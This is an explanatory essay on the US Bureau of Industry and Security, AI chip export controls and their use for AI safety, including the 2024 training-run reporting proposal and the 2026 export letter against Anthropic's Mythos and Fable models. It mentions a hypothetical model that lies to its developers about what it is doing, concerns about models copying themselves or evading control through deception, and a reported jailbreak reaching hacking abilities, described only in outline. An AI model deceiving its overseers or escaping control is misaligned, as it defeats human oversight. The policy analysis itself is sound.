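# The Bureau of Industry and Security as an Ally for Compute-Based AI Safety Goals

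## How the bureau controls AI chips, and why safety advocates look to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its controls cover radars, some firearms and certain commercial satellite items. Since October 2022 they have also covered the most advanced computer chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. An American company must get an export licence from the bureau before selling these chips to a buyer in China.

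This gives a small agency a good deal of influence over where the world's AI computing power, or "compute", ends up. The bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some people who worry about dangerous AI see the bureau as a natural partner, because developers need enormous amounts of compute to build the most capable systems. Others think its purpose of denying technology to rivals, above all China, makes AI more dangerous by speeding up a race between states.

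### The bureau and its legal powers

The bureau has three main units. Export Administration writes the rules and decides licence applications. Export Enforcement investigates violations, and BIS describes its special agents as sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods about to be exported illegally. These two units handle AI chip exports. The third, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, dates from fiscal 2022 and tries to keep technology from foreign adversaries out of American supply chains. The bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler (2026), told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that this office works mostly on a rule against such technology in internet-connected cars.

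A separate End-User Review Committee, with members from several departments, chooses which foreign organisations go on the bureau's Entity List. Listed organisations may not receive controlled US items without a licence.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President the power to control exports. The Secretary of Commerce exercises it on the President's behalf, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and BIS does the daily work under the Export Administration Regulations. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) chapter allows controls for two reasons: to restrict goods that would harm American security by adding significantly to another country's military potential, and to further American foreign policy, which Congress took to include human rights and the promotion of democracy. Officials must also weigh the effect of each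 control on the US economy and on American technological leadership.

Under the act, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The Secretary can notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without writing a general rule, and can demand information from both American and foreign companies. Unlike most federal agencies, BIS can change its rules without first publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. It did so in 2022 to tighten controls on chips and in January 2026 to loosen them.

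### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule put licence requirements on advanced chips, on computers that contain them, and on supplies for supercomputers in China. It also covered the equipment that factories use to make advanced chips. BIS wanted to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. When it revised the rule a year later, it wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance.

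Companies complained about the 2022 rule. One commenter thought it so complex that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and another wanted more time before rules like it took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile what they needed. It had some sympathy with the complaint about complexity, and its October 2023 revision was partly an attempt to simplify the rule.

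The revision also closed a gap in the 2022 rule, which covered a chip only if it was both fast at computing and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had therefore sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. BIS also added a second measure, performance relative to the chip's area, to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

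The chip controls also expanded geographically, from China and Macau in 2022 to a longer list of countries in 2023. BIS would presume approval of license applications for most of the added countries. It would presume denial for Macau, for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and for any company with its headquarters or parent company in one of those places, wherever the chips were going. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the next administration declined to enforce and formally withdrew in November 2026.

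### One chip order, step by step

Suppose an American supplier wants to sell a data-centre company in China a few thousand Nvidia H200s, which are powerful AI chips but no longer Nvidia's best.

The supplier first classifies the item. Each type of controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A supplier who is unsure can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

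Next the supplier works out whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Sales of these chips to China always need one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules in force since November 2026. BIS requires licences for three overlapping groups of countries and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It added those five because of the risk of diversion, in which controlled chips reach a forbidden user through a third party or third country. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. An ordinary sale to a German company in Germany needs no licence, but the supplier must still check the Entity List and ask whether the buyer plans to rent computing power to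 Chinese companies on a large scale.

Then comes the application. Until January 2026 the supplier would have had little hope, because BIS presumed denial for China. That month, in the Federal Register (2026), it announced a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, and so does the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD. The supplier has to certify, with data, that:

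- the Chinese order will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips over a network;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples before shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

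The application must also name the remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Oddly, the same Chinese company would have faced a presumption of denial under the rule if it had wanted the chips for a data centre outside China.

BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* regulations set the stages and deadlines for reviewing the application. Once BIS registers it, the bureau has nine days to ask for more information, decide, or refer the case to the other departments. The Defense Department looks mainly at national security and regional stability, the grounds on which BIS controls AI chips. The Energy Department looks mainly at nuclear proliferation, and the State Department has a wider brief that includes sanctions and crime control. A department that wants a denial must cite a legal basis, and one that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection.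 If the departments disagree, the case goes to a higher level of review.

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | 9 days from registration |
| Review | Defense, Energy and State recommend | 30 days from referral |
| Operating Committee | Its chair | 14 days after the review deadline |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days from the appeal |
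| Export Administration Review Board, under the Commerce Secretary | Majority vote | 11 days from the appeal |
| Final appeal | The President | No limit in the regulation |

A dissenting department has five days to appeal after each committee's decision. With those days added to the ones in the table, the total is exactly 90 days, the limit by which BIS must settle an application or send it to the President. In practice the clock often stops, for instance while the applicant answers questions or officials look into the buyer. In fiscal 2023 the bureau handled nearly 38,000 applications for goods of all kinds. It approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which drew on the last annual report BIS had published.

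GAO found that BIS keeps information about licence applications in several classified and unclassified systems and does not give the reviewing departments ready access to all of it. Officials in those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without asking them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on both points, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further.

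If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the supplier a letter giving its reasons and any changes that might make approval possible. The supplier has 20 days to reply. If BIS approves the application, the licence covers only the items, uses and parties listed in it, usually with conditions, and BIS can revoke the licence without notice.

After delivery, officials may visit the data centre to check that the chips are there and that the buyer is using them as promised, which BIS calls a post-shipment verification. BIS can make a similar visit before it decides on a licence. If the chips have gone elsewhere, Export Enforcement can investigate, BIS can impose civil penalties or put the buyer on the Entity List, and prosecutors can bring charges. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the bureau's agents had helped secure an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme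 to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The current text of the act, as reproduced by the customs-law site CustomsMobile, calls for reports to Congress on licence applications that give the buyer, the item, the estimated value and the decision, along with the date, place and result of end-use checks.

### Why compute attracts safety advocates

BIS built this system to keep military technology from rivals. AI safety advocates took an interest in it because it restricts compute, the one ingredient of AI that governments can plausibly control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early statement of this idea, bases it on four properties of compute.

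Compute is detectable, because training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can withhold chips, while data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and calculate what they can do. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, chip manufacture and the production of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence who builds which systems, and when.

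Later work has kept most of this argument but weakened parts of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and judged how close each was to working. Compute limits go out of date because algorithms improve, which lets developers do more each year with the same chips. Developers can also spread training over several sites, which makes it harder to detect. Software that looks for the signature of AI training has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has tested it systematically against people trying to hide their training.

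Compute is also hard to count in practice. Ansari points out that governments using compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. Meters built into the chips would help, but chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and about four more years to get enough into use. Over roughly the same period, the concentration of chip manufacturing that makes such schemes possible is likely to decline.

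Excludability is also incomplete, because a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. BIS (2026) gave this as the reason for its November 2026 rule on remote access. So the 2024 argument still explains why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, but it is less useful for judging how long that will remain true.

Export controls on AI chips were an obvious working example for safety advocates. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw the 2022 and 2023 rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes a guide to the US agencies relevant to the subject, including a page on the bureau's investigators, *Export Enforcement (EE)*.

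Safety advocates have four main goals that they hope to reach through control of chips:

- They want to slow dangerous development, by limiting how much compute reckless developers, or all developers, can bring to bear.
- They want to see who is doing it, which means knowing who holds enough chips to train a leading model and where those chips are.
- They want to secure models against theft, for example by making strong security a condition of receiving advanced chips.
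- They want to verify agreements, so that states which promise to limit AI can check on one another.

### The case for an alliance

Here, treating the bureau as an ally means actively supporting it, not just benefiting from its work. Advocates would use some of their limited money, expertise and political influence to lobby for its budget, advise its engineers and defend its rules in Congress. The case for doing so has six premises.

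1. The bureau's aims overlap with safety aims. BIS tries to keep advanced AI out of the hands of hostile states, and safety advocates want fewer people to be able to build dangerous systems. The overlap can be partial, but it has to include enough of the cases that advocates worry about, and some of those involve American companies.
2. Its rules can last. Developers plan data centres and chip purchases years ahead, and a foreign government is unlikely to bargain over a control that it expects to vanish. A rule that each administration rewrites would do little for goals that take a decade.
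3. It has the capacity to enforce them. A licence requirement restrains honest companies. Against smugglers and front companies, BIS needs investigators, engineers, and people on the ground in the countries where the chips go.
4. It can hold a line against commercial and political pressure. Chip makers lose sales to the controls, and a President may want to trade them away for something else. BIS must be able to keep a rule that is unpopular with either.
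5. Its controls slow dangerous development. This requires that a shortage of chips really does hold developers back, and that they cannot make up the difference with home-made chips, smuggled chips, rented chips or cleverer algorithms. It also requires that the developers whom BIS slows are among the dangerous ones.
6. They do not speed up a race by more than they slow it. Controls could push China to build its own chip industry sooner, or encourage American companies and officials to treat AI as a contest that they must win at speed. The premise allows for some of this, so long as the slowing effect is larger.

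These premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the controls do not slow dangerous development, it hardly matters how well BIS enforces them. If they intensify a race more than they restrain it, a stronger bureau makes things worse. The controls might instead slow dangerous development on balance, but BIS might be unable to keep them in place when a chip maker or the White House objects. Advocates would then have good reason to support particular controls, perhaps by asking Congress to write them into law, but much less reason to invest in the bureau.

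Another argument for supporting BIS does not depend on the controls slowing anyone down. To enforce its rules, the bureau has to trace where chips go after a sale, check that they perform as the seller claims, find out who is renting time in a data centre, and gain access for inspectors in foreign countries. An international agreement to limit AI would need people who could do all of these things. On this view, export enforcement is practice for such an agreement, which does not yet exist, and some of its methods and equipment could carry over. Someone who believes the present controls are failing, or even making the race worse, could still want the bureau to get better at finding chips.

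## Keeping AI from rivals and making AI safe: where the two aims meet

The case for an alliance starts from the claim that BIS and safety advocates share some aims. BIS practises adversary denial, which means keeping a technology from a rival state even if it would be safe in friendly hands. For example, a perfectly reliable model that would help the Chinese army plan a campaign is a good candidate for denial. AI safety concerns how people anywhere build and use AI systems. A model that deceives its developers or helps a user make a pathogen is equally unsafe in the United States and China.

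Keeping AI from rivals and making AI safe often call for the same action, such as denying powerful chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory. They call for different actions when the dangerous developer is American.

### What Congress asked the bureau to do

The Export Control Reform Act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code ("War and National Defense"), lists its purposes in detail. Officials must keep controlled items out of weapons programmes, terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. They must also preserve America's "qualitative military superiority", strengthen its defence industry and carry out its commitments under international agreements. Nothing in the list deals with technology that could endanger Americans while under American control.

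As well as goods, the act lets the President control what Americans do, anywhere in the world, in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added the security services in 2022 but has not added the training of AI models.

BIS must consider American technological leadership, a duty that is hard to reconcile with any plan to slow AI down. Congress declared that national security requires this leadership and told officials to apply controls in a way that avoids harming it. An advocate who asks BIS to restrain American AI companies is asking it to act against one of its own legal objectives.

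The bureau describes itself similarly. In its guiding principles, BIS calls U.S. security its "paramount concern" and counts a healthy economy and competitive American industry as part of that security. It promises to avoid actions that make American firms less competitive "without any appreciable national security benefits". The Commerce Department's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page includes "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in the bureau's mission.

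An advocate could argue, with some merit, that "security" is broad enough to cover the risk of advanced AI escaping human control, so an official who believed in that risk could act on it. But Congress also provided that officials may use the act's powers only to further its listed objectives, and those powers apply to exports, transfers and a few named activities. Even a worried official would need an export, or something BIS could treat as one, before acting.

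### Four safety goals, measured against denial

Denial does something different for each of the goals that advocates hope to reach through control of chips.

Export controls can slow dangerous AI development in China and other embargoed countries if they actually leave developers there short of chips. They don't restrict American developers and may even help them, since the January 2026 rule puts their chip orders ahead of Chinese ones. The controls therefore only partly serve the goal of slowing every leading developer, and may work against it in the United States.

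BIS learns from licence applications who is buying advanced chips abroad, where the chips will be installed and, for some sales, who will use them remotely. It can use this to build a fair picture of large data centres in the countries it worries about. It has almost no information about those in the United States, because an American company that buys 100,000 chips for a data centre in Texas files no application.

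**Securing models against theft.** The two aims overlap most here. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, gets the model without needing the chips to train it. Congress told the President to protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers to foreigners, which covers this danger well. Licence requirements address it less well, because they bind the company that sends the technology rather than someone who steals it. BIS can ask for better security only as a condition of a licence. Its powers also have little bearing on an American insider who leaks a model to an American group.

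**Verifying agreements.** A state that promised to limit AI would want inspectors in American data centres as well as Chinese ones. BIS is an odd choice to run those inspections, because it has a duty to preserve military superiority over the other party. Still, the act's purposes include carrying out international commitments, and Commerce describes the bureau as responsible for an effective "treaty-compliance system". If the United States signed an AI treaty, BIS could work on it without changing its stated aims.

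### A dangerous model with no foreigners involved

Suppose the company in Texas has only American citizens on its staff. It trains a model on its 100,000 chips, and its testers find that the model lies to them about what it is doing and can write working cyberattacks on power grids. The company does not release the model but uses it internally to help build the next one.

BIS cannot refuse the company a licence, because the company needs none. Nvidia sold the chips inside the country, so nobody exported them. No foreigner has seen the source code, which would also have counted as an export. The company is not helping a foreign army or building a missile. If it hired a German engineer, the bureau might gain authority over what that engineer could see. If it offered the model to customers in Canada, the bureau might claim authority over that too. In both cases the bureau's authority would depend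 on foreign involvement, which does not change how dangerous the model is.

How much this matters depends on where one thinks the danger lies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having a clear lead in advanced models. If dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the most capable systems, they will tend to appear first at companies that denial does not affect. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears a reckless developer in China or theft by a hostile state, but denial misses most of the cases that concern someone who mainly fears developers losing control of the most capable systems.

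However, the government has twice used the bureau's powers on American developers. In 2024 BIS proposed requiring them to report on their largest training runs, and in June 2026 the Commerce Secretary stopped one of them from serving foreigners.

### The 2024 proposal for reports on large training runs

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Because most of this activity crossed no border, the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 rather than export law. The Act lets the President demand reports, records and sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents had delegated that power to Commerce, which had passed it to BIS.

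BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI companies in January 2024. In September it proposed to make the reports regular, in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). An American company would have had to notify BIS if, within the next six months, it planned to:

- train a model using more than 10^26 computational operations; or
- acquire a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

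A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their peak and would take longer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds at the time. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a training threshold a thousand times lower.

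Companies would have had to file notices every quarter, in the middle of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, with shorter deadlines for corrections and follow-up questions. After a notice, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters in a row.

The questions went well beyond what one would expect from an export agency and covered problems that safety researchers had been writing about for years. BIS wanted to know how companies protected their training runs and model weights against attack, and it wanted the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It was concerned that a model might make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, find software vulnerabilities and write attacks on them, or copy and spread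 itself. Its definition of the models it cared about included those that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

BIS justified its proposed reporting requirements by the needs of the defence industry. It reasoned that military manufacturers would build frontier AI models into aircraft, sensors and security software, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable, secure and available. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, then the bureau's head, presented the reports as an extension of its long history of surveying defence suppliers. BIS also wrote that the information would help the government decide whether it needed to "stimulate development" of such models. Officials could therefore have used the same reports to identify a dangerous system or to justify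 funding more models.

Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected that compute thresholds might miss strong models trained with less computing power and might burden open-source projects. The advocacy group ARI noted that the use of the Defense Production Act had stirred some controversy. That is understandable, because BIS had to present the question of whether a company's model could replicate itself as one about industrial readiness.

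Still, this is the closest the bureau has come to covering the Texas case. Under the proposal, the company would have had to tell BIS about its training run before it began, and then hand over the test results that alarmed the company's staff. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, but it could have done almost nothing with them directly, because the proposal let it request information without giving it the power to stop anything. The bureau had plenty of experience running surveys but had not shown that its staff could judge a red-team report. The proposal did well on due process, since BIS published the draft, explained its reasoning and gave the public 30 days to comment.

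President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's entry *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal, since a federal *Regulatory Reform Report* does not list it among the regulatory and deregulatory actions Commerce completed in fiscal 2025. The proposal is dead in practice, but the power to demand the information came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order BIS to try again as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

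### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and argued that it was too dangerous to release broadly. The company later built Fable 5 on Mythos and added safeguards to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Soon afterwards Anthropic released Fable 5 and a new version of the underlying model, Mythos 5.

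On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreigner anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

Lutnick had used the Secretary's power to notify a single company privately, through an "is informed" letter. Commerce uses such letters fairly often to stop particular sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But it had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

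Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had not ordered a complete shutdown, and in principle American customers could have kept using Fable 5 through the weekend.

A reported "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, had alarmed the government. Accounts of it differ a good deal. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises press reports that an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way to reach the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks on them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

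Anthropic gave a much milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak like this from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and wrote that no tester had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. It did not believe that any company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over narrow ones would more or less stop releases of advanced models across the industry.

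A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce did not publish the letter or a technical finding, so outsiders had no good way to tell which of the two accounts was right.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, which allowed the company to supply the model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce had finished reviewing its national security concerns, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on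 Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards.

### Who judged the risk

In July Kessler had to explain the episode to a House committee. He said that the letter had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application would, and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the reported call from Amazon. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory.

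BIS has the legal power to restrict a model but relies on another office, CAISI, to judge whether the model is dangerous. An advocate who values technical judgement about AI should therefore look to CAISI before BIS.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters when everyone should face the same public rules. Congress had some grounds for complaint, since its 2018 act requires export controls to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The bureau's own principles also call for clear rules, applied consistently and guided by precedent. The 2026 letter fell well short of that standard and made a product unavailable worldwide in one evening. The 2024 proposal had met the standard but would have given BIS very little power.

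### The legal arguments

Lutnick's letter relied on a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia.

Mayer Brown thought the government had a factual basis for the second claim, given reports about the models' ability to attack computer systems. Some statutory text also supports the government. Congress wanted the government to identify critical technologies and regulate their release to foreigners "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". Congress presumably did not want a company to escape control by renting out a dangerous technology that it could not sell.

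The arguments against are stronger, at least as the law stood in June. Customers of a hosted model send it questions and receive answers, but never hold the weights or the source code. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network, without any transfer of technology or code, is not an export. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website, and companies had relied on them for years. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS this kind of authority, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS did not have it.

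Mayer Brown had further doubts because the regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Lutnick had not named one. The rule on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, but Lutnick had applied it broadly, including to Canada and Japan. An essay for the Harvard Law Review considered another possible route, in which BIS would have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items. It judged this unlikely because the category that would have covered model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had abandoned in May 2025.

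Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Bloomberg Law (2026), in *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, reported that developers and their customers were worried about how far the government would go. If BIS can regulate anyone's use of a model over the internet, its reach over the AI industry is enormous; otherwise, its power over American developers covers little more than the occasional foreign hire.

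### Was it a safety action?

There is a reasonable case that it was. The government learned of a possible weakness in the safeguards of a model whose developer had warned that the underlying system was dangerous. It restricted the model, negotiated, and restored access, first to defenders of critical infrastructure and then in full once the safeguards had improved. A safety regulator might have done something similar. The Center for American Progress, which strongly opposes the administration, conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also accepted the principle, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

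*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome the order because it could slow AI down. Ball himself called the order "cartoonish".

The first reason to doubt that safety motivated the order is political. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since at least February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the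 fact, and said officials were probably not very frightened of the model. If other companies' models really could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed, safety does not easily explain why only Anthropic received a letter.

Motive is hard to prove either way. The order's design is better evidence, because Lutnick sorted users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal with the jailbreak could have kept using Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities, while a British researcher trying to fix them could not. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access even if they worked on safety. The letter also did not stop the company from training a more powerful model with American staff. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic had no quick way to block foreign users alone.

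The order may well have reduced a real risk for a couple of weeks. But it was directed at an American company in order to keep AI from adversaries, and most of its effect on safety was incidental. It may not have served that purpose well. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China.

### Licensing in all but name

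The order had consequences beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The company called this a short-term step toward a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the OpenAI case answered what many had been asking since the Anthropic letter: whether the government was singling out one company or adopting a policy for the industry.

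Section 3(c) of the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. Companies that have watched a competitor lose its two best products will probably follow it. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued from the start that the programme would amount to involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

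The government now sees some of the most capable American models before release and can delay them, which many safety advocates have wanted for years. But the standards are not public, so outsiders don't know whether officials test for deception or loss of control, or only for hacking and other uses that would help a foreign enemy. The Center for American Progress worried that a president could use such a system to favour friendly companies or to dictate what models may produce. The James Madison Institute, a right-leaning think tank, similarly argued that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

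The arrangement is also fragile. Just Security argued that mandatory licensing without plausible backing in a statute would quickly fail in court. If a judge ruled that using a model over the internet is not an export, or a future Secretary lost interest, the threat behind the voluntary framework would largely disappear.

### Routes to a real safety mandate

Congress could make Commerce responsible for AI safety by law. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce under a new Under Secretary for AI safety. The office would have had $50 million and could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules.

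The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to people in the United States, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking. Developers would have had to follow cybersecurity standards and run a government-designed evaluation before deployment. The office could then have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and prohibited it if the developer had not sufficiently reduced its risks. It would have had to explain its decision, and the company could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. Owners of the largest data centres would have had to report the centres' locations, and sellers of advanced chips would have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

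Compared with the June 2026 letter, this was a proper regulatory process, and nationality played no part in the decision to prohibit a model. But it had two large gaps for safety. First, the office could have required evaluations only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that deceived its developers would have passed if it did not help with any of those, although the bureau's own 2024 proposal had asked about self-replication. Second, the office could have prohibited only deployment, meaning access for someone outside the company, so the Texas developer, which used its model in-house, would never have reached the review stage.

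The senators' bill would also have given the job to the new office rather than to BIS, which was one of eight named agencies the office would have coordinated with. Congress ended its session two weeks after the bill was introduced, and the bill lapsed. The more recent Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act address some of the same problems. The Democrats who will control Congress from January 2027 could take them up, though President Trump would still have to sign the result.

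Commerce could do some of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggested that, once BIS had identified the technical features that worried the government, it could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular list. Developers would then know in advance which abilities would trigger the control. This would remove much of the secrecy, but the rule would still be an export control.

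CAISI is the more promising office for safety work. It has tested models before release since 2024, with the developers' agreement, so it has the technical experience that BIS lacks, but it has no power to compel companies. NYU Stern noted that the June executive order provides for a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and considered this a stronger basis for mandatory review than Biden's order offered.

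Having CAISI test models and BIS enforce is roughly what Kessler described to Congress. It would improve on a letter with no published finding behind it, but it would not change whom BIS can reach. Suppose the Texas company let CAISI test its model, and CAISI found that the model lied to its developers and could attack power grids. BIS could forbid the company to share the model with foreigners, but the company's American staff could keep using it to build the next one.

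## The AI Diffusion Rule, its rescission and the 2026 rule that followed

An alliance with the bureau also depends on its rules lasting through a change of president. The AI Diffusion Rule is the best test of this, because it is the closest BIS has come to using export controls for purposes that safety advocates share. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Four months later, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and no company ever had to comply. A much narrower rule replaced it in November 2026.

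### From single chips to large clusters

BIS's earlier chip controls applied to a few countries, mainly China, and covered even small numbers of chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered large numbers of chips going almost anywhere. The Framework explains that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, so a government that controls where those clusters go has some control over who can train such models. BIS thought there was some risk of theft or diversion even in an allied country with good export controls of its own.

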